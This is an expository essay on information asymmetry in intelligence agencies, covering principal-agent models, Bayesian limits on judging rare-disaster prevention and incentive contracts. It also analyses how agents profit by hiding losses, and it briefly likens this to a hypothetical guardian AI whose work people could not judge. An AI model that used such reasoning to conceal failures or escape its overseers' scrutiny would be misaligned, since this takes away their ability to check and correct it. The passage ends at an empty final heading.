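# Information Asymmetry in Secret Agencies and Why Their Principals Cannot Judge Results

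## Delegation, hidden action and secrecy

Information asymmetry in secret agencies is the gap between what an intelligence or security service knows about its own work and what the people it serves can find out. Examples of such services are the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which runs spies abroad, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The government lets them hide their sources, their methods and much of their spending, because an enemy could use this information to evade them. The same secrecy keeps the information from voters and most of their representatives, who have to judge the services largely by what they report about themselves.

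This is an extreme case of what economists call the principal–agent problem. An agent does a task on behalf of a person or body, called the principal, as a doctor does for a patient, a chief executive for shareholders, or a spy for a public. Hidden action means that the principal cannot see what the agent does. Hidden information means that the agent knows something about the task, such as how hard it is, that the principal does not. The risk that an agent will exploit either of these to act against the principal's interest is called moral hazard. For example, a householder with full insurance against burglary may grow careless about the locks.

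In the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls encountering hidden information in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. Headquarters sent him to the factories to collect figures for a computer model that would advise on where to invest. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their own plants the money. An intelligence service is in much the same position as those factories, because it supplies most of the evidence about how large a threat is, and the size of the threat helps determine the service's budget.

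### Paying for effort that nobody sees

An employer can still induce careful work when the worker's actions are hidden, provided the results are visible. Suppose the owner of a warehouse hires a guard by the month. With a careful guard, nine months in ten pass without a theft; with an idle one, six in ten do. The owner cannot watch the guard but can count the stock at the end of the month. Assume the guard's satisfaction from a wage is the square root of the wage, so the guard values a gamble at less than its average payout. Careful work reduces the guard's satisfaction by 3 units, and another job would provide 10 units.

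If the owner could see whether the guard was careful, a flat wage of 169 would be enough, since its square root is 13, less 3 for the effort. But the owner cannot see this, and a guard on a flat 169 would idle. The owner therefore pays 196 when the stock is complete and 16 when something is missing. Careful work now yields 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 4 − 3 = 10, and idling yields 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10, so the guard gains nothing by idling. Paying a penny more when the stock is complete would make careful work the better choice. The average wage for careful work is 178. The extra 9 compensates the guard for risk, because one careful month in ten still ends in a theft and a wage of 16.

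The general rule for such contracts, in the version with two levels of effort that Holmström gives in the lecture, is

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

Here s(x) is the wage after result x, and u′ is the extra satisfaction from a little more pay. The terms f_L(x) and f_H(x) are the probabilities of that result under low and high effort. The constant λ is set so that the agent will take the job, and μ so that the agent will choose high effort. The wage depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. A result lowers the wage if it is more likely under low effort and raises it if it is more likely under high effort. A result that is equally likely under both should not affect the wage.

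Suppose the owner now walks past the back gate one evening a month. Whether or not there is a theft, a careful guard has the lamp burning on half of these evenings and an idle guard on a quarter. This is a poor test, since careful guards fail it half the time, but it still helps. After a theft, the best contract now pays 121 if the lamp was burning and 9 if it was not. After a month without theft, it pays 205 if the lamp was burning and 169 if it was not. The average wage falls from 178 to 175, which removes a third of the extra amount the owner pays because the guard's effort is hidden.

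Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that an additional signal is worth using if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what the result already reveals. A noisy signal can meet this condition, so even casual supervision can leave both parties better off. The proof assumes that the signal is free and that both principal and agent observe it. Where inspection is expensive, Holmström suggests inspecting only after a bad result, or at random.

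Those conditions matter a great deal for secret work. If the owner can never count the stock and has only the lamp to go by, the contract must pay 361 when the lamp burns and 49 when it does not, and the average wage rises to 205. If the owner cannot see the lamp either, no contract can reward care. The owner can then pay a flat 100 for an idle guard, or pay more and hope the guard is careful. A logbook in which the guard writes "all quiet" every night does not help, because the entry is the same whether or not the guard was careful.

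The lamp contract has a second weakness. The arithmetic assumes that the odds of a burning lamp are fixed, but a guard with 312 at stake will light the lamp and go to sleep. Holmström came to regard this as the larger problem, because most jobs contain several tasks and some are easier to measure than others. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet daily sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. When tasks compete directly for the agent's time and the important one cannot be measured at all, the employer does best to offer no incentive for the measurable task. The employer instead pays a fixed salary and relies on rules, supervision and whatever willingness to work the agent already has.

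### From the voter to the officer

A secret service has a chain of principals. The public elects a legislature and, in a country like the United States, a president. The legislature passes the statutes and votes the money; the president sets priorities and picks the head of the agency, who directs the officers. Everyone in the middle is an agent to those above and a principal to those below. The legal scholars Shapiro and Steinzor (2006) applied economists' principal-agent theory to this chain in *The People's Agent* to ask how much executive secrecy is too much.

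The officer knows whom they met, what the source said and how much of the week they spent on this work. Little of that detail goes beyond their immediate superiors. The head of the agency receives a summary, and its contents depend on how the agency organizes its desks.

In *Implementing Change*, Zegart (2011) describes an example, devised by Bendor and Hammond, in which nobody lies or shirks. Nine analysts each watch one of three kinds of terrorist group in one of three regions. Five of them see rising activity: all three in region A, the al-Qaeda analyst in region B and the Iran analyst in region C. A bureau chief passes on a concern only if at least two of the bureau's three analysts share it, and the director warns the president only if at least two of the three bureau chiefs report one. If each bureau covers one region, only the chief for region A reports, and the president hears nothing.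 If each bureau covers one kind of group, the al-Qaeda and Iran chiefs both report, and the president gets a warning.

Agency heads also have little time to learn what their staff don't tell them. By Zegart's count, CIA directors after the September 11, 2001 attacks had averaged two years in the post, and directors of national intelligence, who coordinate the US intelligence agencies, about a year and a half.

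The president receives finished intelligence and decides on the most sensitive operations, but learns much less about how hard the service tried or what it missed. In Congress, the intelligence committees receive classified briefings that most other members do not. Some superiors have preferred not to know, and some spending has never left a trail an auditor could follow.

The public is last in line for information. It sees the statutes, the occasional scandal and sometimes a spending total. In 2007 the US government disclosed that year's figure for its national intelligence program, more than $43 billion, for the first time since the 2001 attacks. Officials may also give the public false information. In 2013 documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had misinformed Congress by saying that the NSA kept no records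 of Americans' phone calls. Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration*, a 2014 essay sharply critical of the Obama administration, notes that Clapper kept his job and later called his statement "the least untruthful answer" available at the time.

### Two kinds of secrecy, two kinds of failure

Governments usually defend secrecy by pointing to adversaries, and external secrecy keeps information from them. For example, an intelligence service conceals how sharp its satellite pictures are so that a foreign army does not learn what to hide. The service also keeps this from voters, but only because it cannot tell them without telling the foreign army. Internal secrecy keeps information from people inside the same government, as when a case officer withholds a source's name from the analyst who must decide how far to trust the source, or an agency withholds a program from the committee that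 funds it.

Secrecy toward adversaries is hard to separate from secrecy within an agency. Zegart points out that specialization alone makes it difficult for one part of any organization to understand what another is doing, which sociologists call structural secrecy. Classification makes this worse, because the rules that keep information from adversaries also keep it from colleagues. Some internal secrecy is justified on security grounds, since traitors can betray only what they know. But it also shuts out the colleagues and superiors best placed to notice that something has gone wrong. A principal can accept the need for external secrecy without accepting all the internal secrecy that comes with it.

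Observers might notice shirking or abuse by an agent. Shirking means giving less care or effort than the principal is owed, or spending the budget on something else. Law & Liberty cites Secret Service agents who went on drunken sprees in foreign capitals while they were supposed to be guarding the president. The president came home unharmed, so the result did not reveal the neglect. Abuse means using the delegated powers for purposes, or in ways, that the principal has forbidden or would forbid. It can occur without shirking, as when a hard-working analyst uses an interception system to spy on a former partner.

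Distinguishing shirking from abuse matters because measures against one can encourage the other. More pressure for results gives an idle officer a reason to work, but it also gives a zealous one a reason to disregard legal limits. Victims of abuse might complain if they find out about it, but usually nobody knows enough about shirking in a secret service to complain.

### Which agencies can outsiders judge?

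Open agencies can be hard to judge too. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted them by whether others can see their staff's daily work and whether others can see its results.

| Type of agency | Is the work visible? | Is the result visible? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | The Social Security Administration, which pays benefits |
| Procedural | Yes | No | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces |
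| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | The State Department, whose diplomats observe and report |

Resh and Cho (2019) made the second of these questions measurable in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*. They coded more than 20,000 objectives from the performance reports of US federal agencies by whether the agency's own programs could achieve them or whether they depended on other actors and outside conditions. The method relies on published objectives, so it can measure little in an agency that publishes few.

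Law & Liberty suggests that Wilson might well have classed intelligence agencies as coping organizations. That seems right from the public's perspective, but for observers with more access, the classification varies with the task and the observer.

Supervisors cannot watch officers recruit and run human sources, but headquarters can test some of the resulting reports against intercepted messages or later events. To the head of the agency, this kind of espionage is therefore often craft work. It becomes coping work when the agency has no other information on the subject, which is also when the source is most valuable.

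Analysis is nearly the reverse. Inside the agency it looks procedural, because a superior can read the drafts and check the reasoning against the evidence but has trouble judging the result. A report does good through someone else's decision, and a warning that leads a government to act may prevent the event that would have proved the warning right.

Covert action is a secret operation meant to change events abroad while hiding who sponsored it. For the president who ordered it, it comes closest to craft, because the president cannot follow what the officers do on the ground but can see whether a targeted government fell. The public may also see that government fall but never learn that anyone was responsible.

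All three become harder to judge when the aim is to prevent something, because the result is then an event that did not happen. Even a president with every clearance cannot observe that directly.

Ordinary police forces have a milder form of the same problem, so Wilson's advice about them helps show how much secrecy takes away. *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993) argues that one cannot assume the police are at fault when robberies rise or deserve credit when they fall. The usual substitutes, such as response times and arrest rates, measure procedure. Wilson's remedy was to measure results on a small scale, by paying a resident of one neighborhood to count the drug dealers and sleeping vagrants at fixed hours, and by telephoning households before and after the police try something. Wilson also knew intelligence work and sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory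 Board from 1985 to 1990, but it is hard to see how a citizen could measure a secret agency's results in a similar way. The place where the agency operates is abroad or classified, and the people who live there do not know that an operation is under way.

Private schools and hospitals also have vague goals, but Wilson notes that a competitive market eventually tests them, and some go out of business. Intelligence agencies rarely face that risk. Zegart observes that policymakers tend to respond to an intelligence failure by creating another agency, and Congress sometimes rewards the failure with a bigger budget.

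Each of the usual ways of holding an agent to account depends on a visible result, a signal that the principal can observe, or a rival that might take over the work, and secrecy removes all of these. This raises the question of how much accountability is left when the principal sees neither the work nor the result. The same question arises for a guardian AI, a hypothetical system far more capable than people, which humanity would entrust with preventing catastrophes. The people it protected might be unable to judge its work even if they could see every record.

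## Why the absence of disasters says little about a secret protector

Whether a country suffers a major terrorist attack is a poor test of its secret security service, even though people usually judge protectors by what happens to whatever they protect. First, nobody can observe what would have happened without the agency. Second, major disasters are rare, so a decade without one is likely even if the agency is idle. Third, the agency supplies most of what its principals know about the threat, so they cannot tell whether it protected them well or hardly anyone tried to attack them.

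### The missing comparison

The effect of protection is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), which no one can observe. Doctors cannot observe the counterfactual for a single patient either, so they test a drug by giving it to some patients at random and comparing them with the rest. No government will run a similar experiment by withdrawing its security service from half the country.

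The difficulty is greater when an agency protects people by warning them. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) discusses forecasts that look wrong because people acted on them, which the intelligence scholars Richard Betts and Stephen Marrin call self-negating prophecies. In 2018 General Martin Herem, the new commander of Estonia's defense forces, reportedly told the head of military intelligence, "Failure is written into your job description". If intelligence officers warn of war and the army mobilizes, the enemy may call off the attack, and critics will accuse them of raising a false alarm. If they stay quiet and war comes, they have also failed.

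This problem also affects people inside the agency, and secrecy does not cause it. Riehle, who worked for the US government for more than 30 years, once sent an analysis to an official and a few days later saw an operation that was directly in line with it. The official gave no feedback, and Riehle never found out whether the analysis had made any difference.

### Attacks, attempts and effectiveness

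A simple identity shows what a principal would need to know:

attacks = attempts × (1 − effectiveness)

Suppose there are two attacks in a year. Without the agency's protection there might have been two, 20 or 200, which would mean the agency prevented none, 90% or 99% of them. The public sees only the two attacks, so it can't tell which is true. Even a year with no attacks could mean either that the agency stopped them all or that there were none to stop.

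To judge the agency, the principal needs to know how many attacks were attempted, but usually only the agency can estimate that number. The estimate also affects how effective the agency looks. If two attacks succeed, an agency that reports 20 attempts appears 90% effective, while one that reports 40 appears 95% effective.

The share of attacks that a security service appears to stop depends on what counts as an attempt. In November 2022 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said that it had disrupted eight "late-stage attack plots" since July 2021. RUSI's *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK* points out that Britain suffered three terrorist attacks in the same period. If all eight plots count as attempts, there were 11 attempts and MI5 stopped 73% of them. But some plotters lose their nerve, quarrel or build bombs that do not work. If only the plots that would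 have ended in an attack count, and there were two of those, there were five attempts and MI5 stopped 40%.

A count of late-stage plots could also understate how many attacks MI5 has prevented, because MI5 tries to stop plots long before that stage. According to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*, McCallum said in an October 2025 speech that 19 late-stage plots had been disrupted since the start of 2020, and he also cited interventions in "many hundreds of developing threats". Nobody knows how many of those threats would have become attacks.

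A year earlier, McCallum had given a total of 43 late-stage plots, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*. The later total was less than half of that, but the earlier one went back to 2017, according to other press reports. If MI5 counted in the same way both times, at least 24 of the 43 plots came before 2020. That is eight or more a year, against three or four a year afterwards. This is a real change, but the public cannot tell whether there were fewer plotters, or whether MI5 caught more of them early or missed more of them.

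An agency can deter attacks that leave no trace even in its own files. Suppose 200 people would attack an unguarded country, and the agency's reputation deters 190 of them. The other ten try, and the agency stops five. An auditor who read every file would find ten attempts, five of them successful, and would conclude that the agency was 50% effective. In fact it prevented 195 of 200 attacks, or 97.5%.

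An agency can also be honestly wrong about the threat. On Britain's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Chilcot inquiry found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (Gaskarth, 2020, *Accountability and Intelligence*). A principal who relies on the agency's description of a threat accepts the agency's mistakes along with any exaggeration.

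### What a quiet decade is worth

Even if the principal knows the threat exactly and the threat never changes, results are a poor guide to the agency's diligence when disasters are rare. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 1% a year if the agency is diligent and 2% if it is idle, so diligence halves the risk. The principal starts with no idea which kind of agency it has and gives each a 50% chance.

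Bayes' rule tells the principal how far to change its mind:

odds of diligence afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | diligent) / P(evidence | idle)

The last two terms are the probabilities of seeing the evidence if the agency is diligent and if it is idle. A year without disaster has a probability of 0.99 under a diligent agency and 0.98 under an idle one, so it multiplies the odds of diligence by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Ten such years multiply the odds by 1.11, which raises the probability of diligence from 50% to about 53%. The increase is small because a decade without disaster is likely either way, with a probability of 90% under a diligent agency and 82% under an idle one.

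To become about 95% sure that the agency is diligent, the principal needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 20. That takes about 295 quiet years. The warehouse owner in the earlier example needs only eight months without a theft to be as sure of the guard.

For rare disasters, the number of quiet years needed to tell a diligent agency from a negligent one is roughly 3 divided by the difference between their yearly risks. If the risks are 0.1% and 0.2%, that is about 3,000 years. Even an agency that cut a 2% risk to zero would need almost 150 quiet years. Recent CIA directors served an average of two years, by Zegart's count. If diligence cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, two quiet years would raise the probability that an agency was diligent from 50% to 50.5%.

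A disaster is more informative than a quiet year, but it still doesn't justify much confidence. It is twice as likely under the idle agency, so it halves the odds of diligence and lowers its probability from 50% to 33%. It would then take about 68 quiet years to get back to 50%. If half of a government's agency heads are diligent and it dismisses any who have a disaster within ten years, about a third of those dismissed will have been diligent, and 82% of the idle ones will keep their jobs.

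Disasters can also follow good work. In October 1990 a US intelligence estimate forecast that Yugoslavia would break up, probably within a year, and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. Riehle calls the estimate's judgments accurate, but it had little effect on American policy, partly because senior officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union and two of them considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia. Anyone who judged the analysts by the wars that followed would have wrongly concluded that their work was poor.

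Smaller attacks are common enough to learn from, but only if the number of attempts holds steady. Suppose attacks occur independently and average two a year under a diligent agency and four a year under an idle one. Five years with two attacks each would then multiply the odds that the agency is diligent by more than 20. But if the number of attempts doubles, the diligent agency will average four attacks a year and look idle. The principal therefore needs to know the number of attempts, and has to ask the agency. An agency that is good at stopping knife attacks may also still be unprepared for a biological weapon.

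### When the agency reports its own success

Bayes' rule also shows how much a principal can learn by asking. Suppose the agency reports, "We prevented serious attacks this year." If a diligent agency and an idle one would both certainly make this report, the ratio of their probabilities of making it is 1. The principal should be exactly as sure of the agency's diligence as before.

The report may well be true, but it is no more informative than the warehouse guard's nightly "all quiet". If a working agency would always make the report and an idle one would make it 95% of the time, the report raises the odds that the agency is working by a factor of only 1.05. The factor would be 4 if an idle agency dared to make the report only a quarter of the time. The report's value as evidence therefore depends on whether an idle agency would be afraid to make it, and an idle agency has little to fear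 if nobody can check.

On October 13, 2026, McCallum said that MI5's investigation of a 13-year-old right-wing extremist in Britain had enabled a foreign partner "to prevent a lethal attack on their soil", according to Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. McCallum did not name the partner. The partner may have asked for secrecy, which would be a good reason, but a listener still has no way to test the claim.

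In the same speech, McCallum said that operations connected to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests in Britain, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). An idle agency would find arrests harder to invent, because they involve defendants, lawyers and sometimes open trials. Still, an arrest does not prove that an attack would have happened. Outsiders with access to the files can occasionally check such claims more closely, as they did after US officials said in 2013 that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 plots.

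Refusing to answer is no more informative than a routine claim of success. In 2014 journalists reported that the British government was collecting private information about people who played the smartphone game Angry Birds. GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, replied that it did not comment on intelligence matters. The purpose of such a policy is to give the same reply to true and false stories, so that the reply doesn't reveal which are true.

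Overseers with security clearances can ask better questions, but they often hear from only one person. Gaskarth describes how agency heads defend their budgets before oversight bodies, deflect criticism and ask for more powers, while the effectiveness of their organizations remains "a mystery". When the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee investigated the country's conduct in the war on terror, it wanted to question middle-ranking and junior officials as well. The government refused, and the committee concluded that it could not provide full and rigorous scrutiny. Questioning several officials separately would have helped, because it is harder for them to keep a false account consistent than for one well-prepared chief.

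### Unheralded successes, hidden failures

Intelligence officers have long complained that the public hears only about their failures. The best-known version of this complaint comes from President Kennedy, who told CIA staff, "Your successes are unheralded--your failures are trumpeted" (Kennedy, 1961, *Remarks Upon Presenting an Award to Allen W. Dulles*). Dulles was about to leave as the agency's director. Seven months earlier, the CIA had sent Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Castro's forces had defeated them at the Bay of Pigs.

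An agency's successes are harder to see than its failures, because prevented bombings don't make the news. If the agency explains how it prevented one, it may expose the informant or intercepted phone it relied on. Politicians also have reasons to claim successes for themselves and blame the agency for failures. Thomas Fingar, a former senior US intelligence analyst, said that Washington recognized only "policy success and intelligence failure". John McLaughlin, a former deputy head of the CIA, gave the example of Libya's agreement to abandon its weapons of mass destruction program. The public saw a diplomatic victory, but six months of intensive intelligence work had come before it.

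Critics reply that secrecy also hides failures. Gaskarth cites the intelligence scholar Loch Johnson, who observed that no overseer inside the US executive branch uncovered any of the major intelligence abuses that came to light in the 1960s and 1970s; journalists and congressional investigators did. In Britain, activists, academics and the media first drew public attention to the country's part in rendition, the secret transfer of terrorism suspects to other countries. Gaskarth thinks abuse may be more widespread than outsiders realize, because colleagues who protect one another may be keeping other cases hidden.

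Shirking in a secret agency can stay hidden from outsiders even when all the staff know about it. Stella Rimington, who later ran MI5, remembered Peter Wright, one of its spy-hunters, as lazy and obsessive. He wandered about taking over colleagues' cases, carried out interviews "which he never wrote up", and refused to release files that others needed. Rimington found it hard to explain why he had stayed so long. Nobody outside MI5 could have connected his behaviour with an attack or a lost secret.

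Agencies also influence which of their results become public. Willmetts's *The Burgeoning Fissures of Dissent* recounts that Dulles relied on a compliant press to keep the CIA out of public view for most of the 1950s, then promoted the agency when criticism grew after the Bay of Pigs. Britain's official "no comment" policy prevented its agencies from praising their own work or correcting false stories, but Gaskarth notes that selected journalists received plenty of informal tip-offs and briefings.

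The complaint and the reply can both be correct, which leaves the public with little basis for judging the agency. Suppose an agency has 90 successes and 10 failures, and the public learns of three of the successes and five of the failures. The agency can fairly say that the public has the wrong impression. But another agency, with 10 successes and 90 failures, could have the same public record if it advertised three of its successes and hid all but five of its failures. To correct for the bias, the public would have to know what share of the successes and what share of the failures were still secret.

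Secret agencies become somewhat easier to judge over time, because governments eventually declassify documents. Tom Blanton heads the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington that studies US intelligence. In a feature carried by GPB, the public broadcaster in the US state of Georgia, he says the CIA's great successes lay in giving the government better information about the world, which reduced the chance of a nuclear confrontation. He counts the CIA's handling of its agents among its failures. His judgment is more credible than the CIA's own, since he has no budget to defend. But the main success he cites is a war that did not happen, and declassified files cannot show how likely that war was.

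Some scholars have recently tried to correct the imbalance by studying successes as well as failures. *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (Proctor 2025) reviews a 2024 book of the same name, in which Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School collected 16 short case studies of both. In 2017 Rose McDermott and Uri Bar-Joseph had argued that studies of intelligence warning paid too little attention to successes. The book also distinguishes failures in which the intelligence service does not detect and report the threat from those in which it does but policymakers do not act. This distinction would have spared the analysts who warned about Yugoslavia from blame for policymakers' inaction.

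One of the successes concerns Bergen, a company that a firm with Russian connections tried to buy. The government had already created legal powers over such sales because of general warnings that hostile states might use them to acquire sensitive technology. When it received specific warnings about this sale, it used those powers to intervene. Outsiders can study this success because the intervention was public, but they cannot observe what the buyer would have done with the technology.

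The book had to rely on public information, which Proctor acknowledges does not reveal what the services knew or when. It could also include only successes that had already become public in some form. Case studies like these can teach analysts how a good warning works, but 16 cases that the editors chose cannot show how often the services succeed.

The CIA has kept records of its successes too. From 1955 into the 1960s, it compiled quarterly lists of the intelligence estimates that had contributed to national security policy. Riehle noticed that one list includes a July 1958 estimate as a contribution to a policy paper dated two months earlier. He infers that the CIA must have briefed the policymakers from a draft, which is probably right. But the lists covered only estimates that policymakers had used, and some of those could have been wrong. The lists also couldn't include warnings that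 the analysts never wrote. When British analysts reviewed their own forecasts in 1951, they found they had completely missed the Berlin Blockade and the North Korean invasion of the South.

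## Rewards and penalties for preventing rare disasters

A principal who cannot tell from the results whether an agency is diligent can still try to encourage diligence by promising the agency's head a reward if no disaster happens, or threatening a penalty if one does. This can work without the principal ever finding out whether the head was careful, provided that care changes the odds of a disaster, just as it changed the odds of a theft from the warehouse. But when disasters are rare, care changes the odds very little, so the reward or penalty has to be enormous.

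### How much the agent must stand to lose

In March 2005 an explosion struck a BP refinery in Texas, and an investigating panel faulted the company's leadership on safety. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010), in *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, looked for the contract that would best motivate a manager to prevent such losses, which are rare and far larger than the manager could repay.

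In the model, a manager runs a project for a principal, who could be an investor, an insurance company or society at large. Disasters strike at random, at a yearly rate of λ if the manager is careful and λ + Δλ if the manager shirks. Shirking is worth B a year to the manager, in saved effort or diverted money. The principal sees the disasters and pays for them, but cannot see whether the manager is careful. If a disaster costs the principal C, care is worthwhile when Δλ × C is greater than B. National security easily meets this condition. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, reducing the yearly risk by one percentage point is worth $100 million a year to the public, while the head of an agency might gain $10,000 a year by neglecting that risk.

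Suppose the manager shirks for a short time, dt. The gain is B × dt, and the probability of a disaster rises by Δλ × dt. If a disaster would cost the manager H in future income, shirking therefore costs Δλ × H × dt on average. The manager prefers to be careful only if this cost is at least as large as the gain:

Δλ × H ≥ B, or H ≥ b, where b = B/Δλ.

The amount b is the minimum stake, the least that the manager must lose if a disaster occurs. Biais and colleagues prove that any contract that induces care must meet this condition at every moment.

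If care cuts the yearly risk of a disaster from 2% to 1%, Δλ is 0.01 and the stake must be 100 times the yearly gain from shirking. An agency head who could gain $10,000 a year by shirking must stand to lose $1 million. If care cuts the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, the stake must be 1,000 times the yearly gain, or $10 million. The stake depends on the absolute reduction in risk, so it is ten times larger in the second case even though care halves the risk in both. The warehouse guard, who cuts the monthly risk of theft by 30 percentage points, needs a stake of only about three times the monthly gain from idling.

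One way to create a stake is to make the job valuable and dismiss its holder after a disaster. Suppose the job lasts until the first disaster and its holder discounts future income at 5% a year. The salary must exceed what the holder could earn elsewhere by $60,000 a year to create a stake of $1 million when the risk under careful work is 1%. For the rarer disaster, the premium is $510,000. An official who expects to leave within two years has far less to lose, and in the final month can lose little more than a pension and a reputation.

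Governments can give officials more to lose by deferring their pay. Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, considers a prince whose governors may be secretly corrupt, which can cause damaging crises. The prince should defer the governors' rewards for good performance, up to the largest debt that they can trust him to pay. But governors who are owed a lot rarely leave, and they can eventually become an entrenched aristocracy. The prince is also tempted to dismiss them unfairly, because he can sell the vacant office again, so someone has to monitor dismissals. A modern government does not sell the post of spy chief, but a new president may want to give it to an ally. Officials who suspect this will place less value on the previous president's promises.

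### Probation and a smaller operation

A principal cannot take more from an agent than the agent has, a constraint economists call limited liability. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) uses a strict version, in which the principal may withhold payment but may never fine the agent. Without this restriction, the best contract in that model would generally include a fine when the evidence suggests low effort. The head of a security service can lose a job and perhaps a pension, but could not pay for a destroyed city. If a disaster left nobody to impose a penalty, the head would suffer only the disaster itself.

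Under limited liability, past penalties reduce how much an agent still has to lose. If deterring shirking requires a $1 million penalty for each disaster, an agent with $1.5 million of expected future income can lose that much only once. The remaining $500,000 is too little to deter shirking after that. The optimal contract that Biais and colleagues derive deals with this in two ways.

First, the principal puts the agent on probation. After a disaster, the agent's expected future income falls by b and current payments stop. Expected future income then grows as long as there is no further disaster, and payments resume once it reaches a set level. With the same 5% discount rate and a 1% yearly risk of disaster, an agent whose expected future income has just fallen from $2 million to $1 million needs about 12 years without a disaster to get back to $2 million.

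Second, if the agent has too little left to lose, the principal shrinks the operation. The model assumes that the gain from shirking is proportional to the size of the project, since checking two plants takes twice as much effort as checking one. The agent with $500,000 left would keep half the project, which lowers the gain from shirking to $5,000 a year and the minimum stake to $500,000, so the agent again has just enough to lose. The principal does this only when a disaster strikes an agent whose expected future income was below 2b, because a profitable project is worth keeping at full size. If a shrunken project can regrow only very slowly, it eventually shrinks to nothing, even if the agent never shirks.

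The contract makes careful work the agent's best choice, so the principal can infer that each disaster was bad luck. The principal must impose the penalty anyway, because an agent who expected forgiveness would have no reason to be careful. Biais and colleagues assume that both sides can commit to the contract in advance, but governments often cannot. After an attack, a minister may want to keep an experienced security chief, or dismiss a blameless one to calm the public. Myerson finds that it can be efficient to forgive the losses of governors who have little credit left, but only when corruption does little damage.

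Shrinking the operation makes more sense for a refinery than for a security service. A refinery half the size causes half the damage if it explodes, but halving a security service does not reduce the number of terrorists. Zegart observed that governments tend to expand an agency after it fails. Expansion may be right if the agency failed because it had too few staff. But if it failed because of shirking, the model implies that a bigger budget increases the gain from shirking just after the agency's head has lost much of the income that made care worthwhile.

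The model also assumes the principal knows how much difference care makes and how attractive shirking is. In a secret service, the agent usually has the best estimate of both. If the principal believes care cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, but it actually cuts it only to 1.9%, a stake of $1 million is a tenth of what is needed.

### Disasters that stay secret

Biais and colleagues assume that the principal sees every loss. The formula can be extended to secret agencies, although their paper does not do this. Suppose a loss comes to light, and the principal connects it with the agency, only with probability q. Shirking now raises the probability of a penalty by q × Δλ instead of Δλ, so the minimum stake becomes

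B/(q × Δλ).

If care cuts the yearly risk of a loss from 2% to 1%, and half of all losses come to light, the agency head must stand to lose $2 million. If only a tenth come to light, the head must stand to lose $10 million. An agency cannot hide a bombing, although it may be able to hide a warning it ignored. It can hide the loss of an informant, a theft of its files or a failed operation abroad more easily than a bombing.

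The formula resembles a much older rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of catching the offender. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) trace this rule to Jeremy Bentham. When offenders cannot pay that much, some will commit harmful acts that the full fine would have prevented. The authorities can add a prison sentence, but this harms the prisoner and costs the state money. They can also limit punishment to those who were at fault, which spares careful people who had bad luck. But a government cannot limit its penalties to careless security chiefs unless it can tell which ones were careless.

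A larger penalty also gives the agent more reason to hide losses. Suppose an agency head gains $10,000 a year from shirking and faces a $2 million penalty for each loss discovered, and half of all losses are discovered. A careful head expects to lose $10,000 a year in penalties (1% × 50% × $2 million). A head who shirks expects to lose $20,000 (2% × 50% × $2 million) but gains $10,000, so the two are equally well off. If the head can cut the share of losses discovered from half to a tenth with effort worth $2,000 a year, shirking and hiding losses costs $4,000 in expected penalties plus the $2,000 in effort. After the $10,000 gain, the head is $4,000 ahead, compared with $10,000 behind for a careful head who doesn't hide losses.

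The principal can respond by raising the penalty to $10 million, which makes care worthwhile even for a head who hides losses. But the higher penalty also makes hiding much more attractive. A careful head who reports honestly expects to lose $50,000 a year in penalties, while one who hides losses expects to lose $10,000 and spends $2,000 on hiding them. Even a careful head therefore has a reason to spend up to $40,000 a year keeping losses from the people who are supposed to learn from them. Polinsky and Shavell mention the same difficulty in ordinary law enforcement, where high sanctions may lead people to put more effort into avoiding detection. A secret agency needs little such effort because classification rules already cover many of its losses.

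### Rewards for quiet years

Rewards avoid the problem of limited liability, because the principal can always promise more money. But most of the money goes to people who would have collected it anyway. Suppose a government promises its security chief a bonus after ten years without a disaster. If the yearly risk is 1% under a diligent chief and 2% under an idle one, as in the earlier example of a quiet decade, 90% of diligent chiefs collect the bonus, and so do 82% of idle ones. If half of all chiefs are idle, they receive almost half of the bonuses.

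Being careful for ten years raises the chance of a bonus by less than nine percentage points. To outweigh the $10,000 a year that a chief gains by shirking, the bonus must be about $1.15 million. If the yearly risk of disaster is 0.1% with care and 0.2% without, the bonus must be about $10 million, and 98% of chiefs who shirk would collect it. A chief who has a disaster in the third year has already lost the bonus and has nothing to gain from being careful for the remaining seven.

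A bonus of $1.15 million might still be a bargain if it reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster. It would motivate a chief who can protect the country but is tempted not to bother. It would not screen out a chief who lacks the ability, who would still have an 82% chance of making a fortune. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) calls these two problems alignment, which means giving managers the same interests as investors, and separation, which means telling skilled managers from unskilled ones. It shows that contracts which help with alignment may do almost nothing for separation.

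### How to imitate a good record

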